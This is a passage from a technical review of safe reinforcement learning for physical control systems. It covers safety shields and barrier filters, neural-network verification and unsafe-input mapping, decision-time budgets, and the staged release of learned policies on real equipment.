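| Barrier trained on the model's predictions | 94.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| V-OCBF with the learned model of motion | 98.3% |
| V-OCBF with the true equations of motion | 99.5% |

In the last two rows, replacing the learned model with the true equations removed about 70 per cent of the unsafe episodes, and the rest presumably came from errors in the barrier itself. Tayal and colleagues prove that a filter of this kind keeps the system safe from one step to the next if the barrier and its rates of change are exact, but they state that the learned barrier is not a formally verified certificate. An unsafe rate of 1.7 per cent is a large improvement on 51 per cent, but it is far too high for collisions on a real road.

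### Certifying proposed actions

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), which Wang and Zhang published in November 2026, needs no model of motion. It starts with all states that have zero cost. It then removes every state from which fewer than about 10 per cent of the recorded actions lead safely to another state in the set, and repeats the removal on the smaller set. For the car, the first round removes states one step before an unavoidable crash, the second removes states two steps before it, and so on.

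A wrongly removed state cannot be restored, and its loss can cause further removals. MoViL therefore does not remove a recorded state in the first k rounds if k safe steps followed it in the data. Each round uses yes-or-no labels, so a distant danger counts as much as a near one, whereas FOCAL uses discounting, which gives less weight to distant dangers.

Wang and Zhang compared the set MoViL learned with an accurate numerical solution for a simulated car steering around an obstacle. The two sets overlapped by 99.3 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for FISOR. But MoViL classed 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while FISOR made no such errors. FISOR's overlap was lower only because it rejected some safe states, which is the less harmful mistake for a shield.

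When the policy runs, MoViL replaces actions that fail a safety check. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on the highest-reward episodes among those with low cost proposes an action. Two networks estimate the probability that this action leads to a state in the set without a violation, and the action passes if the lower estimate is at least 0.99. Otherwise, the controller compares the rejected action with nine variations on it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. It does not check whether that action reaches 0.99, so the fallback has no certificate and can be the same action that was just rejected.

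MoViL stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 17 tasks tested from the DSRL benchmark. Its average normalised cost was 0.04 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.03 in MetaDrive, or 0.4 and 0.3 units of cost per episode. FISOR had higher average normalised costs, 0.17 and 0.38, and earned less reward, 0.43 and 0.40 compared with MoViL's 0.56 and 0.58. As in the other DSRL comparisons, each result covers only three training runs.

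Much of this seems to come from the certification step. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, behaviour cloning alone earned more reward, but its average cost was close to the limit. Always taking the candidate with the lowest predicted cost lowered the reward and still produced a higher cost than the full method. Each prediction estimates the cost of taking the next action and then following the old behaviour policy, which may be why the predictions work better as an occasional fallback than as the main rule.

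### If the model is wrong

Every shield in this section relies on a model, and a wrong model voids the guarantee. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the model can be crude as long as it covers everything the real system can do. A car model that allows for any braking deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² is less precise than one that assumes 5, but it remains valid on the wet road. The shield also needs a measurement of the current state that is accurate to within a stated error, so the proof has to cover the sensors too.

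*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022) uses a set of plausible models learned from data. Its filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that a backup policy could still recover, even under the worst model in the set. More data usually shrinks the set, which allows bolder actions. The guarantee requires the true system to lie in the set with high probability, and it covers a fixed number of steps. It could not cover an unlimited number if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, because one may eventually push the system out of the safe region whatever the policy does.

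Both of these replies still require a model, though not an exact one. Krasowski and colleagues also describe work by Fulton and Platzer, who check recent transitions against the model while the system runs. This kind of monitor can reveal that the guarantee no longer holds, but perhaps only after something unexpected has happened.

### Excessive caution

A valid shield can still block so much that the policy becomes useless. In Krasowski and colleagues' example, an overcautious shield would keep a car standing at the side of the road forever.

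*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that this loss of reward is avoidable in principle. If the filter is permissive enough, the best policy that runs through it earns as much in the long run as the best safe policy. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, filtered policies had no safety violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered ones.

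This condition is hard to meet, though. A shield computed from a few hundred records has wide intervals and blocks many safe actions, so the theorem is of little use for it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrive, but a blocked action produces no data, and learning whether it is safe may require trying it. On a critical system, that would mean running the live experiments that the shield was supposed to prevent.

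*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if a shield intervenes only at the last moment, the system may oscillate at the edge of the safe set, as the policy repeatedly pushes it towards the boundary and the shield pushes it back. Krasowski and colleagues suggest moving unsafe actions some distance inside the safe set instead of to its edge.

### When no safe action remains

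If a shield blocks every action, the controller still has to do something. A well-designed shield should prevent this situation. If the system starts in a feasible state, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to leave another safe action available, then a safe action exists at every step. This guarantee again depends on the model being accurate. A skid on unexpected ice can put the car in a state that the shield was supposed to rule out.

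Shields therefore need a rule for states where no action meets the safety threshold. One kind of projection filter plans several steps ahead at each decision. If it cannot find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last valid one, which ends in a state where the system can stay safely. Galesloot and colleagues permit the least risky action and any others within a small margin of its risk, but their theorem assumes that every state has an action above the threshold, so it does not cover these states. In a hospital, the sickest patients are the most likely to be in such states, so the guarantee may not cover the patients for whom doctors would most want it.

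### Training with the filter

A policy that trains behind a filter may come to depend on it. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) is designed to let a humanoid robot operate without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make one hard to use on such a robot. During training in simulation, a barrier function corrects each unsafe action, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with the size of the correction and with how far the action falls short of the barrier condition. The policy thus learns to propose actions that need no correction.

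They first tested this on a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts:

| Used in training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, the policy that had trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training at all. It had never experienced the results of its own unsafe actions, so it had not learned to avoid proposing them. Adding the penalty during training largely solved this. Training with the penalty alone was nearly as effective, coming within a percentage point of the combined method. The difference grew to about four points when random disturbances affected the robot's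 motion, with 91.7 per cent for the combined method and 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions while the policy was learning.

Yang and colleagues then ran a policy trained in simulation on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when an operator's command would have steered it into them, and it climbed 0.3 m steps that a policy without the barrier training could not climb. They report no success rate for the real robot.

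Turning off the filter raised the failure rate in simulation from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent, and it also removes any proof of safety that the barrier provided. That may be acceptable for a robot that stumbles on a staircase. For an insulin pump or a chemical plant, it is better to keep the filter on and use this training to make it intervene less often. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone tests, policies trained with a penalty for interventions needed the fewest interventions and earned the most reward.

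## Trading processing time for more reliable guarantees

Before deployment, a computer can spend hours or days training and analysing a policy, and a slow calculation only delays the project. Training one FOCAL policy, for example, took Keswani and colleagues about three hours on a data-centre processor. After deployment, every decision has a deadline. A walking robot that adjusts its motors 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds to read its sensors, choose an action and check it. An insulin controller that sets a new rate every hour has time for almost any calculation.

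A check that takes a minute could therefore run before every insulin dose, but on the robot it is useful only before deployment. The most thorough checks on a neural network take much longer than a minute.

### Searching for an unsafe input

The simplest kind of verification checks a single decision. The engineer specifies a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, and asks whether any input in X makes the network produce an output in Y. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every distance reading that sensor noise could produce in that situation, and Y contains every output that would make the robot drive forward.

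Testing random inputs from X may find a violation but cannot rule one out. An exact search can rule out violations in many policy networks because they consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can quickly check whether that function produces an unsafe output.

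The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which doubles with each added neuron. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns. FOCAL's networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. Good solvers skip most patterns, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

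If an exact solver finds a violation, it returns the input that caused it. Marzari and colleagues recommend these solvers for debugging, since an engineer can reproduce the failure and look for its cause.

### Enclosing all possible outputs

*Bound propagation* avoids the search. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value. The final range contains every output the network could produce. If this range does not overlap the unsafe set, the network is safe for all inputs in X. If it lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every input in X is unsafe. If it partly overlaps the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only values that the network never produces.

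Suppose a tiny network sets an insulin dose from x, a scaled glucose reading between 0 and 2. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

dose = h₁ − h₂

The dose rises with x until it reaches 1, then stays there. The engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Over the whole input range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the calculation bounds the dose between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range overlaps the unsafe set of doses above 1.5, although the true dose never exceeds 1. The upper bound is too high because it combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, and no single value of x produces both.

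Splitting the input range reduces this error:

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | Enclosure of the dose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Inconclusive |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 | Safe |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Inconclusive |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Safe |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Safe |

The proof takes five runs instead of one. With a limit of 1.1 instead of 1.5, it would take 33 runs, because the pieces between 1 and 2 could be no wider than 0.1. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The artificial pancreas uses five glucose readings, so halving every range once gives 32 boxes, and doing so three times gives 32,768.

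A tighter enclosure can make most of these runs unnecessary. In the example, h₂ is never less than x − 1, and h₁ equals x throughout the range. The dose is therefore at most x − (x − 1) = 1, which proves safety in a single run. Modern verifiers use straight-line bounds like this one and adjust their slopes to tighten the enclosure. They can also split on a neuron instead of an input, analysing the cases where it is on and off separately. *PREMAP* (2024) recommends splitting inputs when there are few of them and splitting neurons when there are many.

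Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools and found that bound-propagation tools were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of checks on reinforcement learning policies grew. Any method that keeps splitting the problem until it has an answer still takes exponential time in the worst case.

### From one decision to a whole run

A proof about one decision covers only the policy, not its effect on the patient. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still violate safety over a long run because small errors compound.

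Whole-trajectory verification includes the environment. It starts with a set of initial states, computes a set containing every action the policy might take there, and uses a model of the system to compute a set containing every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from those next states. If none of the sets of states includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe for the number of steps calculated, provided that the model is right.

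Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so the excess accumulates. If every step made the enclosure 5 per cent wider than it should be, it would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps and would probably overlap something unsafe. Splitting the enclosures reduces the excess but multiplies the work at every step. Marzari and colleagues identified this growth as the main obstacle and found no standard benchmark for comparing whole-trajectory methods.

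The type of policy also affects the proof. A policy with an internal memory may respond differently to the same reading, so the proof has to cover every memory state that a real history could produce. Transformers, which the constrained decision transformer uses, take histories of varying length as input and do not reduce to linear pieces as ReLU networks do. An engineer who expects to need a proof should therefore consider the type of policy when choosing the training method.

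### Mapping every unsafe input

A map of the unsafe inputs shows how much of the input space is unsafe and where, which a yes-or-no answer does not. Engineers can use the map to decide where to collect more data or retrain, and a shield could use it to intercept bad decisions. Finding an exact map is #P-hard. The class #P consists of counting problems, and counting the unsafe inputs is at least as hard as searching for one.

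The methods in the table below were tested by mapping inputs to a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, called VCAS, and to a network that brings an aircraft back into formation, called Dubin's rejoin. *Coverage* is the share of the unsafe region, by volume, that the map includes. *Error* is the share of the map that is not actually unsafe. Marzari and colleagues list these results in their July 2026 survey:

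| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

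The exact map of VCAS took an hour and three-quarters, although *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) gives the network's size as only one hidden layer of 21 neurons. In that paper's test, the mapped region was the set of inputs for which the network gives the first of its nine advisories. That advisory is not dangerous in itself, so the timings measure how hard it is to map a chosen output and are not evidence that a tenth of some collision risk remains.

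PREMAP uses bound propagation with splitting to collect regions in which every input provably leads to the chosen output, so its error is zero. It stops when its coverage, estimated from random samples, reaches a target set by the user. The 90.8 per cent coverage therefore depends partly on that target, and more processing time would increase it.

RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced, replaces most of the proof with sampling:

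1. It runs the network on random inputs and labels each one according to whether the output is unsafe.
2. It trains a group of decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and the method keeps the boxes that contain only unsafe samples.
3. It draws n new samples from each box that has too few, and discards the box if any of them is safe.

With R as the smallest acceptable share of unsafe inputs in a box, and δ as the allowed probability of accepting a worse box, the required number is:

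n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(R)

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,379 samples. The same calculation bounded a policy's violation rate after a series of clean episodes. The number does not depend on the size of the network, so a larger network only makes each sample slower. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of samples, while reducing δ a thousandfold, from 0.001 to 0.000001, only doubles it.

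The formula applies only if the box is fixed before the samples are drawn. RF-ProVe skips step 3 for boxes that already contain n training samples, but the trees selected those boxes because every sample in them was unsafe, so the formula does not strictly apply to them. Drawing fresh samples for every box would fix this and take little extra time.

ε-ProVe is an earlier sampling method from the same line of work. It relies on a single decision tree and can break the map into so many pieces that it exhausts the computer's memory.

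### The missing tenth

The two kinds of mistake in these maps have very different consequences. RF-ProVe's 0.06 per cent error consists of safe inputs marked as unsafe, so a shield that used the map would sometimes intervene unnecessarily. The 9.5 per cent that the map leaves out consists of unsafe inputs, and the shield would let the policy act on all of them.

Suppose a network makes unsafe choices on 1 per cent of its input space, and a shield blocks them using a map that covers 90.8 per cent of that unsafe region. Unsafe choices then remain on 0.092 per cent of the input space, or about one input in 1,100. This elevenfold reduction is worthwhile if the harm is wasted energy, but it does not guarantee that an aircraft will avoid a collision.

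Volume is also a poor measure of risk, because some inputs occur more often than others in real systems. The missing tenth may consist of combinations of altitude and climb rate that no aircraft ever reaches, or it may contain the close encounters in which the network matters most.

When one failure would be catastrophic, the engineer needs a map that contains every unsafe input, even if it also includes some safe ones. PREMAP can produce this kind of map too. On a vehicle-parking network, it took between 1.0 and 1.3 seconds to enclose each chosen region completely, while the exact method took more than 50 minutes for each. The enclosures were 6 to 10 per cent larger than the true regions. A shield based on such an enclosure would block every dangerous decision of the kind the map describes, along with some harmless ones. On a large network, the enclosure may be much looser, and the shield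 would then block many more harmless decisions.

### Policies that are easier to verify

An engineer can also reduce the computation that verification needs by choosing a simpler policy. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) uses decision trees, which compare one variable at a time with a threshold. A tree divides the state space into boxes with one action each. A verifier can split a set of states exactly along the edges of these boxes, so it does not have to approximate the policy as it would a neural network.

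VESPA, which they released in November 2026, alternates between verification and training:

1. The verifier starts with the set of all permitted initial states and divides it among the tree's boxes.
2. It uses the known equations of motion to enclose the states that follow each action, and repeats this for up to 200 steps.
3. If a set reaches an unsafe state, the verifier traces the failure back to the earlier states that led to it.
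4. Training continues with half of its episodes starting from those earlier states, and the verifier checks the new policy.

They tested this on two small simulated tasks. In MountainCar, the car has to get out of a valley within 200 steps. None of the 12 original policies did so from every starting position. Within five rounds, VESPA produced a fully proved policy in 53 of 60 runs. The same loop without the traced failures did so in 46 runs, so much of the improvement came from training further and checking again.

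In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole. The average number of steps with a proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no policy had a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory. Performance fell from an average of 496 balanced steps out of 500 to 423.

One verification took a median of 23 seconds on MountainCar and 180 seconds on CartPole, using powerful graphics processors. These times are short for a calculation done before deployment, but MountainCar has only two state variables and CartPole four, and the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables.

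The CartPole tests also show why an engineer might want a proof. König and colleagues chose six policies with nearly perfect scores, but none passed verification for 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. An "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm, because the enclosures are larger than the true sets, so the researchers also searched for real failures. One policy failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a failure, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 25 million episodes.

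König and colleagues go too far in concluding that probabilistic guarantees are insufficient for safety-critical systems, though their example is a good argument against relying on small tests. A VESPA proof applies to a set of equations, which may omit a real cart's friction, worn bearings and delayed sensors. A statistical bound from runs of the real cart is formally weaker, but it includes those effects. Engineers need both the proof and the statistical bound when the equations are uncertain.

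### When a safer calculation arrives too late

Once a policy is running, the time for each decision matters more than the hours of analysis behind it. Keswani and colleagues measured how long several offline-trained policies took to complete 1,000 steps of Walker2d, the simulated walking robot with a speed limit. The times include the simulator's own work:

| Method | Time for 1,000 steps | Normalised cost | Normalised reward |
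| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISOR | About 18 s | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| FOCAL | 1.43 s | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| CPQ | Under 1 s | 4.10 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | Under 1 s | 4.04 | 0.14 |

The two fastest methods exceeded the cost limit by a factor of about four, so some extra processing was worthwhile here. But FISOR, the slowest, had a higher cost and a lower reward than FOCAL. FISOR is slower because its diffusion model runs a network several times for each action, whereas FOCAL's policy produces its candidates in a single pass.

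A robot that makes 100 decisions a second has 10 ms for each. FOCAL meets this deadline at 1.43 ms per step, but FISOR takes 18 ms. The simulator accounts for little of the difference, since CPQ and COptiDICE completed a whole step, including the simulation, in less than 1 ms. By the time FISOR has chosen an action, the robot's state has changed, and the action may no longer be suitable. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 36 cm in 18 ms. FISOR's good safety results in simulation do not reflect this problem if the simulator waits for each action.

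The engineer could run the loop at 50 Hz instead, which allows 20 ms for each cycle. FISOR would then fit, but with almost no time left for the sensors. The robot would also hold each action for longer, so the policy might need retraining and would certainly need retesting. For the hourly insulin controller, both methods are far faster than necessary, so the difference in speed is no reason to prefer either.

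These figures are averages from an NVIDIA A100, which is far too expensive for a small robot and uses far too much power. On a chip seven times slower, FOCAL would use the whole 10 ms. An average can also hide occasional slow steps, and a single late action may make a robot fall. Engineers should therefore measure the slowest decision on the hardware the system will use.

Extra processing time can still make a single method somewhat safer. When Keswani and colleagues increased FOCAL's number of candidate actions on Walker2d from 16 to 64, the normalised cost fell from 0.42 to 0.31 and the reward from 0.72 to 0.69. But more candidates cannot protect against a danger the hazard critic fails to detect.

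### Computing the shield in advance

A shield that simulates many possible futures before each action may be too slow for a fast control loop. One solution is to calculate, before deployment, a set of states from which the system can always remain safe, as Krasowski and colleagues did in their benchmarks. During operation, the shield then only has to check that every possible next state lies in this set.

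For the car approaching a wall, the stopping-distance formula reduces this check to a few arithmetic operations. Systems without a formula need a table, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values for each variable, a table for four variables has 100 million entries, and a table for six has a trillion. A very large table also takes time to search, which may restore some of the delay it was meant to remove.

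If a factory rearranges its machines or a car has to tow a trailer, the engineer must recompute the shield before the system can run again.

### Computing the shield between decisions

Some systems have idle time between decisions. A service robot that has entered a corridor does not have to choose its next turn until it reaches the far end. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, use this interval to calculate the risks of the next decision:

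1. When the robot enters a corridor, the shield lists the positions that the other robots could occupy by the time it reaches the end, with their probabilities.
2. For each corridor the robot could take next, the shield calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a fixed number of further steps, called the horizon.
3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks every corridor whose risk is too high compared with the safest one.

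If another robot chooses its route in the meantime, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty. The shield examines only situations that the robot approaches, so it does not need a table of every possible state.

The test in step 3 uses a number δ between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the confidence level here. The shield permits a choice if δ times its risk is no greater than the lowest available risk, so it always permits at least one. With δ = 0.5, a choice may be up to twice as risky as the safest. If the safest corridor has a 40 per cent risk of collision, the shield also permits one with 80 per cent. For a severe harm, the engineer should set δ to 1 whenever the lowest risk is high, so that the shield permits only the safest choice.

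Könighofer and colleagues tested the shield on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake around a maze. The calculation time grows exponentially with the horizon. On an ordinary laptop processor, the slowest of 200 calculations took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes.

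They compare this with a similar game in which other researchers needed about six hours to precompute a shield with a horizon of 10. The comparison is rough because the games differed and the precomputed shield covered every state. At one second per decision, the online method would use six hours of processing after 21,600 decisions. Its advantage is that it spreads the work over time the system would otherwise spend waiting.

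With a horizon of 15, the shielded snake never lost through a collision during training. After training, it won about 96 per cent of games, compared with 54 per cent for the unshielded one. The shield had an accurate model of how the opponent chose its routes, but a factory robot might not have an accurate model of how people walk through the building.

A short horizon can also miss dangers that develop slowly. At 100 Hz, the controller of the car that needs four seconds to stop would make 400 decisions in that time, far more than any horizon in these tests covers. The engineer would have to use longer steps in the model or combine a short horizon with a precomputed set of safe final states. A 100 Hz loop also allows only 10 milliseconds per decision, which is too short for a calculation that takes a second.

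### Moving a slow policy's knowledge into a fast one

If the policy itself is too slow, an engineer can use the slow model for training and run a faster one. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called DRCORL in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. They note that even improved diffusion models need about ten refinement steps for each action.

DRCORL first trains a diffusion model to imitate the recorded behaviour. It then trains a simple network that outputs the centre of a bell curve over actions. This training favours actions with good estimated outcomes and penalises actions that are unlikely under the diffusion model. After training, the diffusion model is no longer needed, and the simple network produces each action in a single pass.

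At each update, DRCORL trains the network to increase reward if the estimated cost is well below the limit and to reduce cost if it is well above. Near the limit, it combines both updates after removing the parts that conflict. To avoid underestimating the cost, it trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of the spread of their estimates to the average.

The simple network is less flexible than the diffusion model. Suppose the records contain some drivers who passed an obstacle on the left and others who passed it on the right. A diffusion model can represent both choices, but the simple network's bell curve has only one centre, and averaging the two choices would steer the car into the obstacle. Guo and colleagues use a penalty that favours one of the recorded choices, which makes this mistake less likely.

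DRCORL met the cost limit on all four simulated running tasks, with normalised cost between 0 and 0.89 and normalised reward between 0.68 and 0.88. It chose actions faster than the diffusion and transformer policies in the comparison, but more slowly than the simplest networks. These tasks are a narrow test because they all involve a speed limit and none requires a choice between two routes.

Guo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the new policy's discounted cost, based on how far the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a departure of 0.01 on their scale, the formula adds at least 1,414 to the old policy's cost, even if one of its terms is zero. The discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the limit offers no practical protection at these settings, and the fast policy needs its own test or verification. The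 fast policy is a single ordinary network, which is easier to check with the verifiers described earlier than a diffusion model is.

### A procedure for choosing a method

The choice depends on the deadline, the severity of a failure and the quality of the available model. An engineer can work through them in this order:

1. **Set the time budget.** Take the interval between decisions and subtract the time for reading sensors and moving the equipment. Measure the slowest response of each candidate policy and shield on the real processor, and reject any combination that does not fit.
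2. **Prepare for a late answer.** Krasowski and colleagues point out that when there is too little time to calculate the set of safe actions, a failsafe controller is the only feasible replacement. It should be ready before the main calculation starts, and the engineer has to show that it is safe in the states where it may take over.
3. **Classify the worst failure.** If harm is minor and adds up over time, a policy that meets an expected-cost limit may be enough, and an incomplete map of unsafe inputs can guide improvements. If one failure could kill somebody, treat every input that the verifier has not proved safe as unsafe.
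4. **Match the guarantee to the model.** Use the table below, and choose a simpler policy if verification takes too long.
5. **Repeat the analysis after every change.** Retraining the policy, replacing a sensor or altering the equipment can invalidate a proof, so the time for verification has to fit the update schedule as well.

| Available model | Long gap between decisions | Short gap between decisions |
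| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable equations, few variables | Whole-trajectory proof, or a shield that plans ahead at each step | Whole-trajectory proof, or a precomputed safe set with a quick check |
| Reliable probabilities for a large number of states | Online shielding | Precomputed shield for a simplified model that covers the real system |
| No reliable model | Single-decision proofs and statistical tests | The same, with a fast policy such as FOCAL or DRCORL |

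The bottom row gives no guarantee that the system will stay safe. A single-decision proof can still enforce a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose. If a failure would be catastrophic, however, the engineer should keep the conventional controller until there is a better model or enough evidence from live tests.

The hourly insulin controller has plenty of time to compute, but its patient model is its weak point. It should use the hour between doses to predict each candidate dose's effect on many plausible patients, and reject doses that would be dangerous for any of them. For a walking robot controlled at 100 Hz with well-measured mechanics, the engineer should do the heavy calculation beforehand and run only a fast policy and a brief check in each control cycle.

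## Releasing a policy in stages on real equipment

A policy that has passed every check on a computer can still meet a faulty sensor, a worn valve or an operating condition missing from the model. Engineers therefore hand over control gradually. The policy first runs in simulation, then alongside the existing controller without acting, then with limited control of the equipment, and finally with full control. Before each stage, the engineers should write down what evidence they need to let the policy proceed, what would make them stop it, and what will take over if they do.

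| Stage | Evidence needed to proceed | Signs of trouble | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Enough independent runs within the cost limit, including runs with biased sensors and altered equipment | Results that differ widely between training runs; failures that cluster in certain states | Keep the existing controller and retrain |
| Beside the existing controller | Every answer arrives on time, and process experts accept the policy's reasons for differing from the existing controller | Proposals outside the permitted range; readings unlike the training data | The existing controller, which never gave up control |
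| Limited authority | No harm and few interventions across all the conditions the policy will face | Shrinking safety margins; limits that cut in more and more often | Automatic return to the existing controller, or a safe shutdown |
| Full authority | A continuing clean record through seasons, wear and maintenance | Slow drift in performance; more alarms than before | The same, with regular tests that it still works |

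### How many clean runs are enough

After n independent runs without a failure, an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is a shortcut for the earlier calculation, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Three thousand runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million such runs, which would keep one machine busy for 57 years if each run lasts ten minutes. A thousand simulated copies could finish in three weeks, but the bound on the failure rate would then apply only to the simulator.

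Many benchmark results rest on 20 test episodes, which would miss a one-in-1,000 failure 98 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the engineers retrain the policy to correct the fault, they must start counting again because they have a new policy.

The runs have to be independent and resemble future use. Three thousand runs in one mild week, for example, give almost no evidence about how the policy will handle a valve that sticks in frost.

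Independent protection reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose the tolerable rate of accidents is one in a million runs, and an *interlock*, a device that automatically stops the equipment when a measurement crosses a limit, fails at most 1 per cent of the times it has to act. The policy can then require the interlock to act in at most one run in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean runs to show. Another 300 clean tests of the interlock would support the 1 per cent failure limit. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so confidence that both hold is at least 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the policy and the interlock fail independently, but they can fail together if both read the same faulty sensor.

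### Testing faults in simulation

Simulation is the only stage where engineers can deliberately cause failures. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, did this for a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. Their policy adjusts the plasma current, the heating power and the height of the plasma relative to its width to try to keep the stored heat energy and a measure of magnetic stability on target. They froze the trained policy and then changed the simulator.

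In one test, the researchers added a constant error to the energy reading. As they had hoped, the policy adjusted the equipment to bring the reading back towards its target. This shows that the policy reacts to measurements and has not just memorised a sequence of commands, but also that a bad sensor will make it adjust the equipment wrongly. If the reading is 20 MJ too high, a policy that brings the reading exactly to its target leaves the true energy 20 MJ too low. An interlock therefore needs its own sensor.

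In another test, Choi and colleagues changed at once the model of heat flow, the conditions at the plasma's edge, the density profile and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbs. They report that control remained robust, and they describe transfer to a real tokamak as a possibility. The policy came from a single training run, so the result does not show how often the same training would succeed.

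A policy can also fail at this stage while looking safer than the policy it is compared with. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a policy to dock a small refuelling spacecraft with another spacecraft. The task had seventeen operational limits, including a cone-shaped approach corridor and a maximum closing speed that depends on distance. During training, the simulator could end a run when the policy broke a limit, and was more likely to do so for larger violations.

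They compared the policy with a linear quadratic regulator, a conventional controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort:

| Controller | Successful captures | Limit violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 100% | On 33.1% of steps |
| Learned | 78.7% ± 21.1% | One-third of the conventional controller's overall rate |

If both violation figures use the same measure, the learned policy still broke a limit on about 11 per cent of steps. It also missed more than one capture in five. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after a miss. The spacecraft loses some fuel if it can back away and try again, but drifting into its client could destroy both.

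The comparison is also weak because the conventional controller's squared-error formula cannot represent many of the limits. Model predictive control would be a stronger baseline because it can include limits directly. If the ±21.1 is the spread between training runs, an engineer who trains once could easily get a policy that captures in fewer than 60 per cent of attempts.

Arora and colleagues intend the network to run without a supervisory monitor. Given these figures, neither controller seems ready to leave the simulator, especially the learned one if it runs without a monitor.

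### Running beside the existing controller

In the second stage, the policy receives live measurements and calculates its commands, but the existing controller still runs the equipment. This is the shadow mode that researchers used for the AI Clinician. It exposes faults that don't show up in a simulator, such as late answers, missing readings and a sensor that reports in the wrong units.

Shadow mode, in which the policy runs alongside the existing controller without acting, cannot show the effects of the policy's commands, so the useful evidence is in the decisions where the two controllers disagree. If they agree on 95 per cent of decisions, experts should spend their time on the other 5 per cent and ask whether the policy has found an improvement or made a mistake.

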